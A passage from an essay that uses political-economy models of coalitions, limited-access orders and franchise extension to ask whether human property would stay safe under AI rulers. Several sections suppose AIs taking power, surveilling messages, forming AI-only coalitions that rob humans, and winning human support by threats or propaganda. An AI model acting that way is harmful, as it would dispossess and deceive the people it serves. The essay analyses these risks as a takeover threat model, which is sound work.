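To check whether fear of retaliation was holding people back, the experimenters ran a version in which the computer shuffled the followers' labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Paid followers then resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent. The share of robberies defeated because both followers resisted rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

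Private messages worked because they let the victim find out whether help was coming. The victim and the paid follower defeated the leader 48 to 70 percent of the time when both said they would resist, but at most 4 percent of the time when the follower did not say so.

These students risked a few dollars, not prison. Weingast was also writing about groups, which might behave more selfishly than individuals. But *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) had a small team make each decision and found that followers resisted and leaders robbed at the same rates as when individuals decided.

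In an earlier experiment with strangers, Cason and Mui found that messages raised the share of rounds without robbery from 7 percent to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on the kind of message. Purely selfish players should have ignored the messages, since a promise to help a stranger you will never meet again is easy to break. Some people evidently help victims at their own expense.

The results suggest why rulers want to know what their subjects tell each other. Cason and Mui cite China's rule that people must register with their real names before posting on microblogs. AI rulers that ran the telephone and computer networks could read most messages and identify anyone who offered to help.

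### Allies who may turn on each other

In Weingast's model, the ruler can rob a group but never gets rid of it. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a harsher case, in which members of a ruling group can permanently remove each other.

Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the total can remove everyone else. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each gains when someone else is removed. Nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later. After Lenin's death, Stalin sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then removed Bukharin.

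If three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, a coalition needs more than 6 of the total 12 to remove someone. Any two of them have enough to remove the third, so one of them seems about to lose everything.

But if the people with power 3 and power 4 removed the one with power 5, the person with power 4 would hold more than half of the remaining 7 and would then remove his partner. The person with power 3 can foresee this, so he refuses to join. In either of the other pairs, the person with power 5 would remove his partner afterwards, so the weaker partner refuses there too. No pair forms, and all three survive even though none of them cares about the others.

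If a fourth person with a power of 0.1 joins, the first three hold 12 out of 12.1 of the total power, and they already know that they are safe with each other. They remove the newcomer because each gains a slightly larger share without endangering himself.

Being strong can be as dangerous for a person as being weak. If the fourth person has a power of 10 instead, the total is 22 and the other three together hold 12, so they can remove him and be safe afterwards. Any coalition that includes him is unstable, because he would dominate it.

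The general method for finding stable coalitions is to start with the smallest and work upwards. One person alone is stable. A larger coalition is stable unless it contains a smaller stable one that is strong enough to remove the rest. When members are nearly but not exactly equal in power, groups of one, three, seven or fifteen are stable. A group of four is not, because three of them could remove the fourth without having to fear that they would then remove each other.

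### When the strong need the weak

A weak owner is therefore safe if every coalition strong enough to remove her would go on to remove one of its own members. That member has a selfish reason to keep her, since he would be next. The table shows what happens to an owner with a power of 1 alongside two stronger parties.

| Powers of the two strong parties | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | They remove the owner |
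| 5 and 4 | All three survive |
| 5 and 3 | The 5 removes both of the others |

In each case the owner has 1 unit of power, and removing anyone takes more than half of the total. If the two strong parties have 5 each, neither could overpower the other once the owner was gone, so neither needs her. If they have 5 and 4, the party with 4 needs her to stay. While she is there, the party with 5 holds only half of the total power and can't remove anybody alone, but without her it could remove the party with 4. If they have 5 and 3, the party with 5 has more than half of the power even when the other two stand together, so it needs nobody's help to remove her.

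If the strong parties were AIs and the weak owner were humanity, people could be safe with very little power. Next to AIs with powers of 500 and 499, a power of 1 would be enough. But there has to be a gap between the AIs, and people's power has to at least equal it. People would lose their protection if the weaker AI caught up or if the stronger one pulled a little further ahead. With three AIs at 3, 4 and 5, people with a power of 0.1 would be in the position of the newcomer.

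If a single AI could overpower everyone else combined, people would have no protection under either model. The AI wouldn't need any group's support, so nobody could stop it by withholding theirs, and it would have no rivals to balance.

If there were several AIs, Weingast's solution would at least be possible. Suppose a leading AI needed the support of one of two AI factions and offered one of them a share of what humans own. Humans couldn't stop it themselves, so both factions would have to resist on their behalf. The factions might do so if they feared being next. But a rule that protects only AIs from losing property without payment is just as clear as one that protects every owner, and it would serve the factions equally well as a focal point. If they settled on the AI-only rule, they could let the leading AI rob humans without either faction seeing it as a threat.

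### What the models leave out

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that each member's power is fixed, and a change in power can easily upset the balances they describe. In the group whose members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, if the strongest member's power grew to 8, it would have more than half of the total and could remove the others. The two weaker members might foresee this, but they couldn't prevent it by removing the strongest early, because the member with 4 would then remove the member with 3. AIs that improved at different speeds would often face this problem.

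A person can also save himself by becoming weaker. If the person with a power of 10 permanently reduced it to 3.5, the stable coalition with the least total power would be 3, 3.5 and 4. That coalition would form because it gives its members the largest shares, and it would remove the person with a power of 5 instead of him.

Their model also leaves out any losses from fighting. Removing the newcomer with a power of 0.1 raises the share of the spoils that goes to the player with a power of 5 from 41.3 to 41.7 percent, so even small losses would outweigh the gain. Li, Roland and Xie instead model a king's council in which challenging the king is violent and destructive, and they ask which divisions of power can prevent such wars.

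The prospect of losses in a fight would protect weak humans less well than it protects the newcomer. The newcomer has almost no power and therefore almost no share for the others to divide. Humans under AI rule might have almost no power and still own a great deal, so the AIs would gain much more by removing them. The AIs would also lose little in a fight against people who can't resist.

Neither model leaves much room for people's convictions. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, studied 750 members of the Restoration Parliament and concluded that the settlement after 1688 achieved more by building a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views on the main disputes than by securing property. Rulers also value agreement because it helps hold a coalition together. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey research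 on how dictators stay in power, including by giving loyalists jobs that require competence.

AIs could share goals much more often than human politicians do, because an AI can be copied. If AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5 were copies with exactly the same goals, they would pose no threat to each other and would act like one AI with a power of 12. A weak owner would then lose any protection that came from rivalry between the AIs.

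In the coalition model, nobody gains from a rule that protects everyone, because production doesn't depend on whether people feel safe. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2010) add private investment to the model. Rulers would like people to invest but would then be tempted to seize the result. They therefore share power with more people than they otherwise would, because the larger group can commit itself to protecting property. But more people then share the rents of power, so taxes on capital are higher than they should be. Human rentiers would benefit from this arrangement only if the rulers wanted investment that humans alone could supply.

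Gillian Hadfield and Weingast go further in *What Is Law?* (2012) and explain how a general rule could work without a ruler to enforce it. Their example is a market in which sellers sometimes cheat buyers. Buyers can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him, but only if enough of them join in, and they disagree about what counts as cheating. An institution that publicly classifies actions as wrong or permitted lets them punish the same actions. Hadfield and Weingast developed the argument in several papers, which they later summarised in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014).

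A buyer who has not been cheated will join a boycott if it preserves a rule she expects to need herself. Suppose she loses 4 today by joining and gains 2 from the rule in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.8, those later gains are worth 8 today, so she joins. She will do this only if she thinks the rule covers enough of the wrongs she cares about.

AIs could protect human property in the same way. An AI that had lost nothing might refuse to trade with one that had robbed the retired teacher, to preserve the rule against theft. This works if ignoring one robbery would weaken the rule for everybody. If the AIs could stop protecting humans and go on protecting each other, the AI would still lose 4 from the boycott and gain nothing.

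## Peace by sharing privileges: limited-access orders

AIs that defended each other's property but not that of humans would be following an old pattern. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), North, Wallis and Weingast argue that for most of the past ten thousand years, states have kept the peace by giving valuable privileges to powerful insiders and shutting everyone else out. They set out an early version of the theory in a 2006 working paper.

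They call such a society a limited-access order, or a "natural state". It reserves valuable activities, such as long-distance trade or running a court, for members of the dominant coalition, and only members can form organisations whose agreements the state will enforce. In an open-access order, anyone who meets impersonal criteria may own property, start a company or found a political party. They estimate that about 25 countries, with 15 percent of the world's people, had reached open access by 2009.

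Olson's theory begins after the stationary bandit has driven the other gangs away. North and colleagues object that this assumes away the hardest part, because no ruler is personally stronger than all his armed followers combined. In the lecture slides *History in the Shadow of Violence*, Hall (2025) tallies how Roman emperors died between AD 14 and 395. Assassins killed more than a third of them, and only about as many died of natural causes or accidents.

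### The price of peace

Imagine two armed groups in a valley. If either disarms first, the other can destroy it, so both stay armed. They can still stop fighting if they divide the valley and each recognises the other's control of the land, workers and trade on its side. Both halves produce more in peacetime. The extra income is a rent, and each group receives it only as long as neither attacks.

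The coalition games of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin leave out the losses from fighting. In this theory, those losses are what hold the coalition together. Hall writes the condition for peace as

R > P·π − c

where R is what a group gets from peace, P is its chance of winning a war, π is the prize for the winner, and c is what the war would cost the group, including lost trade. The condition has to hold for every group that could start a war.

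Suppose the valley's rents are worth 100 in total, the groups share them equally, and a war would cost each group 20. If the groups are equally strong, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting and gets 50 from peace. The table shows what happens when group A grows stronger.

| | A's share in peace | A's gain from fighting | B's share in peace | B's gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
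| Equal strength | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| A's chance of winning rises to 80% | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| B gives up 15 to A | 65 | 60 | 35 | 0 |

In the middle row A attacks, because its old share is now too small. In the last row both groups again prefer peace. A coalition therefore has to share rents roughly in proportion to each member's capacity for violence, which Hall calls the proportionality principle.

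The bargain can fail even when a peaceful division exists. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and B, which hasn't noticed how strong A has become, thinks its own chance is 65 percent. A then demands at least 60 and B at least 45. Those demands total 105, but the valley is worth only 100, so they fight. North and colleagues add that privileges are often hard to divide. A lord who controls the salt trade can't easily hand over a tenth of it. Bad harvests, new weapons and price changes keep shifting who is strong, so coalition members may renegotiate at any time, and the losers may forfeit property that had seemed safe for decades.

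The bargain also includes keeping other people out of business. Suppose the groups let anyone trade in the valley, and competition cuts each group's rent from 50 to 25. The farmers are better off. But whoever won a war could close the trade again, so the prize is still worth 100 and fighting is still worth 30 to each group. That is more than the 25 each gets from peace, so the peace breaks down. A monopoly that looks like greed may also be preventing a civil war.

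Most members of a real coalition are not soldiers. Priests, merchants and officials produce or collect the rents, and they rely on armed allies for protection. A merchant might be allowed to sell salt because of who he is and which lord is his patron. If the lord loses power, the merchant can lose his business even if he has done nothing wrong. His property right is a personal privilege, so someone else with the same goods and skill has no claim to it.

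Coalition members have also used personal ties to give each other more to lose from war. Hall gives the examples of rival families that intermarried or exchanged hostages, often children.

### Fragile, basic and mature orders

North and colleagues divide limited-access orders into three types according to the organisations they can support, though the boundaries are blurred.

In a fragile order, the coalition barely holds together. Its members change sides too often to be bound by complicated rules, so the law is simple. The Salic law of the Franks, in early medieval Europe, was largely a list of fines for specific offenses. The fine was 15 solidi (gold coins) for stealing a castrated pig or cutting off a man's middle finger, and 600 for killing a count. Fixed fines discouraged violence and gave the victim's family a way to end the matter without a revenge killing. Such a society was far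 from having courts that could protect a company or a long lease. North and colleagues put Haiti and Somalia among the fragile orders of their own time.

A basic order, such as the Aztec Empire, has a durable state but no durable organisations outside it. In 1428 three allied city-states in the Valley of Mexico defeated the leading local power and founded what became the empire. Its leaders immediately began giving conquered land to warriors and nobles. Merchants called the *pochteca* held the exclusive right to trade in luxuries and over long distances, and only people who had attended the nobles' schools could rise to the highest positions. The merchants had their own guilds and ranks, but all these organisations were part of the state.

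A mature order can support organisations that the ruler does not directly control, such as the city of Lille under the French kings. Louis XIV conquered Lille in 1667 and signed a treaty listing its privileges. The city was a legal entity separate from the people who ran it, and it could borrow more cheaply than he could. But when the Crown ran short of money, it created new posts in the city government and offered them for sale, and the council had to borrow to buy them. Louis XV charged the city 703,300 livres to confirm its old privileges, which the citizens regarded as a breach of those privileges. Louis XVI took little interest in honouring them.

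Societies can also move backwards. North and colleagues describe how Nazi Germany went from a mature order to a basic one in the 1930s by forcing independent organisations under state control.

### The three doorstep conditions

A mature order may reach a point from which open access becomes possible. North and colleagues call the requirements for reaching this point "doorstep conditions". These conditions allow members of the elite to deal with each other impersonally, without regard to who the other person is.

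**Rule of law for elites.** The courts must treat all members of the elite by the same rules, even if everybody else gets worse treatment. In 1100 Henry I of England promised that when one of his tenants died, the heirs could take over the land for a fair fee. Over the next five centuries, English law came to recognise a single kind of elite landowner, the freeholder. Once all freeholders had the same right, a ruling against one of them set a precedent against the rest, so they all had reason to resist it. Land also became easier to sell to whoever could use it best, since a buyer no longer needed powerful friends to keep it.

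**Organisations that outlive their members.** A partnership has to be formed again when a partner dies, but a corporation continues, so people can make long contracts with it without asking who will run it in thirty years. The state must also outlive its rulers, since a charter gives little protection if the next king can ignore it, as the citizens of Lille discovered.

**Consolidated political control of the military.** This condition requires one political organisation to control all the armed forces under rules that limit how it uses them. As long as factions have their own troops, merchants and bankers need armed patrons, and a deal between clients of rival patrons may collapse as soon as fighting starts. If a single faction captured the army, the likely result would be tyranny, because the other members of the coalition could not hold it to its promises. The Soviet Union had a consolidated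 military but never came close to open access.

The English navy is an example of what impersonal dealing can achieve. In the 1660s one man, Denis Gauden, supplied its food, buying provisions on credit and waiting for the government to reimburse him. In 1665 the government owed him almost £426,000. Suppliers had to guess who would be paid first, which depended on connections. In the following century the navy paid with bills that suppliers could sell for cash on the financial market. Connections no longer mattered, several large firms could compete for contracts, and paying late would make the navy's next loan more expensive. The food improved so much that during the Seven Years' War a fleet could stay at sea off the French coast for six months.

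### Why would insiders let everyone in?

The doorstep conditions give secure rights only to the elite. North and colleagues call these conditions "necessary, but not sufficient" for open access, and say that a society may stay on the doorstep or fall back.

They think elites who had no initial wish to share may still agree to turn their separate privileges into rights that all of them hold equally, because a powerful man's privileges are in most danger from other powerful men. In the American states, the fight over corporate charters went further and opened a privilege to any applicant. Until the 1840s, a group that wanted to form a bank or a canal company usually needed a special act of the legislature, and legislators could reward their friends. Several states also borrowed heavily to support such companies, on the promise that taxpayers would never have to pay. When that promise failed,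 reformers argued that letting anyone form a corporation would end the corruption, since nobody would need to court a politician for a charter. Eight states wrote this right into their constitutions between 1842 and 1851.

North and colleagues write that extending elite rights to larger groups "follows quickly once citizens' rights are defined and enforced". They offer several reasons. Courts and registers that already deal impersonally with a thousand people can serve a million at little extra cost. A wider market brings more gains from trade, and shareholders benefit when more people can buy shares. Party leaders can win elections by giving the vote to new supporters.

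This is the weakest part of the theory. An elite might want all of these benefits, but the book doesn't show that they outweigh the rents an elite gives up. In the valley, opening trade halved the income of both armed groups. The history of English land also makes "quickly" look doubtful. By North and colleagues' own account, elite landowners had the rule of law by 1660, but copyholders, who held land under the custom of a local manor, did not get the vote until 1832, and then only if their property was worth at least £10 a year. North and colleagues could reply that Britain did not meet all three conditions until the late eighteenth century, which would shorten the delay to a few decades.

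Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. North and colleagues object that this treats the elite as a single actor, when Britain's 1832 reform mainly moved seats in Parliament from one part of the elite to another. They accept that pressure from the masses mattered in later reforms.

### The violence trap

If open access makes countries rich, poor countries have a strong reason to copy it. *The Violence Trap* (Cox, North and Weingast, 2019) explains why most do not. A country can usually open access safely only once its economy is specialised and integrated enough, but its economy usually can't get that far until access is open.

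A complex economy makes violence less attractive in two ways, according to an abstract published by King's College London for a seminar by Weingast. Fighting destroys more because it disrupts more business, and the winner gains less because profits are harder to confiscate. Suppose the valley developed such an economy, so that each group would lose 35 in a war and the winner would gain only 70. For equally strong groups, fighting would be worth 0.5 × 70 − 35 = 0, so they would keep the peace even if open trade left them with only 25 each. But the valley has to open its trade before it can develop, and at that stage fighting is still worth 30. Neither group can therefore safely begin the reform, even though each can see that both would be safe once it was complete.

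Cox and colleagues studied how long regimes last before they fall violently, using data on 697 regimes in 162 countries since 1840. Hall reproduces the results. The table gives durations in years for countries at different levels of income per person.

| | Poorest half of countries | 75th to 90th percentile of income | Richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of regimes lasted no longer than | 2 | 4 | 34 |
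| Half lasted no longer than | 7 | 12.5 | 60 |
| Three quarters lasted no longer than | 17 | 45.5 | 88 |

Violent changes of regime matter to owners because property rules can change with the regime, as Kling points out in *Barry Weingast on Violence*. Suppose an investor in a poor country builds something that takes 21 years to pay for itself. If regimes there have an even chance of surviving any seven-year period, the one she started under has only a one in eight chance of lasting all 21 years.

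The typical regime in a fairly prosperous country lasted just five and a half years longer than one in the poorest half of countries, while the typical regime in the richest tenth lasted almost five times as long as one in the fairly prosperous group. This fits the idea of a threshold, since a steady effect of income would produce a smoother rise. But the figures can't establish causation. Wealth may prevent coups, stable government may create wealth, or something else, such as a long history of effective administration, may produce both. A trap requires both of the first two effects, but regime durations would vary with income in much the same way if only one of them existed.

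### Objections

A more basic difficulty is that the theory is hard to test. It predicts that a coalition will hold when each member's rents exceed the gain from fighting. But measuring a rent requires knowing what someone would have earned otherwise, and North and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that nobody observes this. Nobody knows a faction's chance of winning before a war, either. So a historian can say that the rents were large enough whenever a coalition survives and too small whenever it collapses. North and colleagues answer that they set out to provide a framework for interpreting history, not a formal model with explicit tests. That describes the book fairly, but it means that their many historical cases illustrate the theory and do little to confirm it.

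They do report one test that their theory could have failed. If states reduce violence, people in large societies should show fewer injuries than people in small ones. Richard Steckel and Wallis examined skeletons from the Americas and found that people in small foraging groups had significantly more injuries inflicted by others. This supports the claim that early states reduced violence, but it doesn't show that they did so by sharing rents, because a single stationary bandit would also have stopped his subjects from killing each other.

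The types can also be hard to apply. Rome had sophisticated law and many independent organisations, but North and colleagues conclude that the Roman Empire moved back and forth between the basic and mature types for four hundred years. The open-access order, in which competition steadily removes every unfair advantage, looks rather like the competitive market of an economics textbook, and lobbies win favours in rich democracies too. North and colleagues reply that all governments try to create rents, but that a government has much more difficulty reserving them for a narrow group when it lets anybody organise against it.

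Their account of the transition is based on Britain, France and the United States. They admit that this leaves out the Dutch and the Swiss and that later countries will not follow the same path. They defend the choice by arguing that any theory of the transition has to fit the countries that went first. They also think South Korea and Taiwan have been going through something similar over about fifty years.

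Robert Bates and Charles Tilly give war a larger role, arguing that European rulers had to build strong states and raise more revenue because they kept fighting each other. North and colleagues respond that such accounts start with a ruler who already monopolises violence, whereas seventeenth-century kings faced subjects with armies. They also point out that the United States opened access without the pressure of global military competition.

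### A coalition of AIs

If several AIs each controlled some of the world's weapons and power stations, they would have the same problem as the armed groups in the valley. They might solve it the same way, by dividing up territory, industries or computer chips so that each had more to lose from a war than to gain. They could even exchange something like hostages, for instance by letting each AI run another's electricity supply.

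This kind of peace could be dangerous for human owners. When group A grew stronger, B had to give up part of its share to prevent an attack. An AI in B's position might prefer to offer its rival human property instead. Human property would then be most at risk when the balance of power among the AIs was shifting.

Under this theory, humans would get a share only in proportion to the trouble they could cause. If they had a 1 percent chance of winning a prize of 100, and fighting had a cost of 20, Hall's condition implies that fighting would be worth −19 to them, so they would keep the peace even if they received nothing. If they still owned a large part of the world's land and stocks, their wealth would be far out of proportion to their power, and North and colleagues expect a coalition to take privileges away in that situation.

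Humans could cause trouble for AI rulers even if they couldn't win a war against them. While humans still ran some of the mines, ports and power stations, they could stop work, and that alone might earn them a place in the ruling coalition. Once machines did these jobs, sabotage would be the main threat humans had left. Suppose saboteurs could destroy property worth 5 a year. The AIs would pay up to 5 a year to prevent it, or less if guards were cheaper. They would have no reason to pay more to humans who owned more, and they would pay only people who could do the damage, so someone like a retired teacher would probably get nothing.

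Some members of past coalitions had influence without large armies. In 751 the pope recognised Pippin as king of the Franks, although the Franks already had a king from another family. Pippin later sent an army to Italy to fight the pope's enemies. The pope's approval could persuade other powerful Christians that a king was legitimate, and Pippin was willing to fight for that. Humans might have similar influence if AIs had been trained to accept one another's authority only when humans had approved it. Rival AIs would then want human support. But they might get it by threats or propaganda, and they would have no use for it once they stopped caring what humans had approved.

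### Impersonal rights for AIs only

AIs might meet the doorstep conditions more easily than human elites did. An AI with backups can survive the loss of any machine it runs on, so it resembles an organisation that outlives its members. Another AI could sign a fifty-year contract with it without worrying that it would die and leave an incompetent heir. The two would need a rule for when an updated version is bound by its predecessor's promises, but company law already deals with the same problem when one firm takes over another.

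Copying would also push AIs towards impersonal rules. If every AI were entitled to an equal share of something, one AI could make a thousand copies of itself and claim a thousand shares. AIs would probably attach rights to registered organisations instead, so it would not matter which copy appeared in court. Controlling the military might be harder, because handing weapons to a common authority would carry the same risks as building an enforcement agent.

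Nothing in this requires the AIs to include humans. An impersonal rule treats everyone in a class alike, but somebody has to decide who belongs to the class. Roman law treated a town, but not a slave, as a legal person that could have rights and duties. AIs could likewise run courts that are fair to every registered AI but don't let human owners bring a case.

Human owners would have one advantage over copyholders, who had to win rights they had never had. They would begin with titles that existing law already recognises, so the AIs would have to deliberately exclude them. But Lille's privileges were also well established, and kings still changed the terms when they needed money.

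The motives that North and colleagues suggest for widening access would mostly be weak for AI rulers. AIs would gain little from human customers and investors, because these people's money would come from property that the AIs could take. A ruling against one English freeholder threatened the rest, but a ruling against the teacher would threaten AIs only if the law put her and the AIs in the same class.

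Competition between factions looks more promising. British politicians gave more people the vote partly because they hoped the new voters would support them. An AI faction might similarly protect human owners in return for help against a rival, if humans could still provide any.

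## How people outside the elite win secure rights: Acemoglu and Robinson

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites shared power mainly because they feared a revolution. British politicians may not have extended the vote to gain supporters. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the House of Commons, passed a reform that gave the vote to many working men, and his party lost the election the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that both parties thought public pressure had made reform inevitable, and that each wanted the version that would hurt it less. The reform increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns but by only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives had most of their support.

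### Inclusive and extractive institutions

Acemoglu and Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail* (2012) sorts institutions by whom they serve. Inclusive economic institutions let most people choose their own work and profit from their talents. They secure private property, apply the law without bias, let new businesses enter the market and provide the public services people need to compete. Extractive economic institutions take income and wealth from one part of society to benefit another.

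Secure property rights do not make institutions inclusive if only a few people have them. In Barbados around 1680, one of the book's examples, sugar planters' property was very safe, but about two thirds of the population were slaves and therefore part of that property. A planter could buy land or sell a slave and count on the courts to enforce the deal, partly because most of the judges were large planters themselves.

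Acemoglu and Robinson call political institutions inclusive if they spread power widely and the state is strong enough to keep order, and extractive if either condition fails. Extractive political and economic institutions tend to support each other, because a narrow elite writes rules that enrich it and then uses the money to stay in power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu thinks today's largest AI companies are extractive, because their ownership is concentrated, they influence regulators and they rely on harvesting data and attention.

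Acemoglu and Robinson also distinguish two kinds of power. De jure power is what the law assigns, such as a vote or a veto. De facto power comes from the ability to fight, strike, disrupt or pay. A crowd that could burn down the town hall has de facto power even if none of its members can vote.

De facto power often fades quickly, because crowds go home and strikers run out of money. De jure power can last much longer, so people who are briefly strong have reason to demand a change in the rules that will still help them when they are weak again.

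### Why the elite gave up control

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of voting rights explains why an elite might share control when it could share some money instead. Suppose four fifths of the people are poor and earn 10 coins a year each. The other fifth, the elite, earn 60 each, hold all political power and pay no tax. Average income is 20.

In most years the poor are too badly organised to threaten anyone. But in one year out of ten, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, they could rise up and seize everything. The fighting would destroy 48 percent of the economy, and the poor would share the rest. They prefer this to getting no concessions if

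μY/λ > y

where μ is the fraction of the economy that survives, Y is average income, λ is the poor's share of the population and y is what a poor person earns now. The left side is 0.52 × 20/0.8 = 13 coins a year, which is more than 10, so they would revolt.

The elite would lose everything in a revolt, so it looks for something to offer the poor. It could tax all income and divide the revenue equally. Taxes can only go so high, because at very high rates people move their wealth into work that tax collectors can't reach. Suppose the limit is 50 percent. At that rate a poor person pays 5 coins a year, receives 10 and ends up with 15. That is more than the 13 from a revolt, so the poor would not revolt if they could rely on getting 15 every year.

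But they can't rely on it, because the elite gains nothing by paying once the danger has passed. The table shows what each option is worth today to a poor person with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Option | Yearly income | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| No concession | 10 | 100 |
| One payment now | 15 this year, then 10 | 105 |
| A payment whenever revolt threatens | 15 this year and in about one later year out of ten, otherwise 10 | 109.5 |
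| Revolt | 13 | 130 |
| The vote | 15 | 150 |

The vote is the only offer worth more to the poor than a revolt. Once they can vote, they are the majority of voters and set the tax at 50 percent every year, whether or not they could still revolt. Each member of the elite then has 40 coins instead of 60, but a revolt would leave them with nothing. The elite gives up control because nobody would believe its promise to share the money if it kept control.

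A promise to pay whenever revolt threatens is worth

[y + T(1 − δ(1 − q))]/(1 − δ)

where T is the poor person's net gain from a payment (5 in the example), q is the chance of a threat in any year and δ is the discount factor. This reaches 130 when q is about 0.56. If the poor could threaten a revolt more often than that, the elite could keep control and buy them off each time, since frequent threats would force it to keep paying.

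Strong popular movements may therefore be less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under Bismarck but remained under the control of a small elite until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended real political power sooner.

*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the proposition that contains this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. The example is more complicated between the extremes. Suppose a threat came in three years out of ten, and the poor expected to receive the vote the next time. Taking one payment now and waiting would be worth about 141 to them, so they would not revolt, and the elite would prefer to pay and delay the reform. If a threat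 came once every ten years, waiting would be worth only about 129, so the poor would still insist on the vote.

The model also makes some assumptions that favour the poor. Revolts always succeed. Nobody stays at home and leaves the risk to others, because the rebels can deny such people a share of the spoils. Once the poor have the vote, nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this last assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder after they have formed political parties, though they acknowledge that coups happen.

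### When the elite can safely refuse

The poor get concessions only while they would gain more from a revolt than they would lose. In the next table, incomes and the one-in-ten chance of a threat are the same, but revolts are more destructive.

| Share of the economy destroyed | Income after a revolt | What the elite concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 13 | The vote |
| 57% | 10.75 | Payments while revolt threatens |
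| 60% or more | 10 or less | Nothing |

Making revolts more likely to fail has the same effect. Suppose a successful revolt again destroys 48 percent of the economy and leaves the rebels with 13 coins a year each, while failed rebels are left with 5. If the chance of success is p, rebels can expect 13p + 5(1 − p) coins a year, which is more than the 10 they get without revolting only if p is above 62.5 percent. If a police force reduces that chance to 60 percent, the elite can safely concede nothing, even though a revolt would still be more likely to succeed than fail.

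If both the elite and the people outside it can see that a revolt would no longer be worthwhile, the elite stops making concessions and there is no unrest. An observer might take the calm as a sign that people were content.

### Did fear of revolt extend the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson test the theory mainly by looking at whether unrest came shortly before reform. In Britain, the Luddite riots of 1811 to 1816, the Peterloo Massacre of 1819 and the Swing Riots of 1830 preceded the Reform Act of 1832. Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 preceded Disraeli's reform, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish conservatives accepted full democracy in November 1918, soon after revolutions in Russia and Germany.

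Redistribution followed. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. In 1870, 40 percent of British ten-year-olds were enrolled in school, and by 1900 all of them were.

A change in ideas would not explain the timing as well as the threat of revolution does. Europeans were reading Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, long before most elites shared power. But Acemoglu and Robinson do think changing attitudes gave women the vote in Britain. The suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never seriously threatened a revolution. Giving women the vote also did not shift much wealth from rich to poor.

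The evidence from Britain is disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister Earl Grey telling Parliament that the aim of his 1832 reform was to prevent a revolution. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misread Grey's statements, and also reports errors in how they present their evidence.

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, accept that the possibility of violence helped extend the vote, but doubt that it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. They argue that many members of the elite wanted a larger electorate because it would push politicians to spend more on public goods, such as clean water, and less on favours for a few supporters. Some of the rich would therefore have gained from reform even if the poor had posed no threat.

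Riots were also common in nineteenth-century Europe, so a historian could find some before almost any reform. The essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, which draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's work, warns that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

The vote also brings redistribution less reliably than the model implies. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found no uniform decline in inequality after countries became democratic, and inequality tended to rise where land ownership was very unequal. Even after the poor win the vote, wealthy people may block higher taxes by lobbying, buying newspapers and financing parties.

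### Growth that frightens rulers

In 2001, Robinson published a model of an elite that builds too few roads. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), he and Acemoglu concluded that very secure rulers and rulers with strong competitors both tend to allow growth, while those in between are the most likely to block it for fear of losing power.

Suppose a railway would raise a ruler's revenue from 50 to 60. If nobody can remove him, he builds it. If he has strong rivals and a 50 percent chance of keeping power with or without the railway, he also builds it, since his expected revenue rises from 25 to 30. But if the railway would reduce his chance of keeping power from 90 to 70 percent, his expected revenue would fall from 45 to 42, so he blocks it.

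Acemoglu and Robinson's examples include the Austrian emperor Francis I, who opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution into the country, and the Russian tsars, who built few railways until they lost the Crimean War. Losing to a more industrial enemy made backwardness more dangerous for the tsars than growth.

AIs that humans could never remove would have no reason of this kind to keep people poor, but AIs with a less secure hold on power might restrict human businesses, schools or computers to prevent a challenge. Human owners might therefore be in more danger soon after a handover than later, when humans could no longer threaten the AIs' power.

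In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson describe freedom as a balance between the state and society. If the state is much stronger, it becomes despotic. If it is too weak, people live with feuds or under a "cage of norms", customs that restrict how they live and are enforced by punishment. Between these extremes is a corridor where the state is strong but citizens are organised well enough to control it.

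Staying in the corridor takes constant effort, because a state that gets better at collecting taxes or watching its citizens can escape their control unless the citizens also get better organised. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after a Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Humans would find it hard to keep up with a government of AIs that improved every few months. They could use AIs of their own to read laws and check accounts, but those AIs would have to be nearly as capable as the rulers and stay loyal to the humans.

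### Settlers, schools and growth

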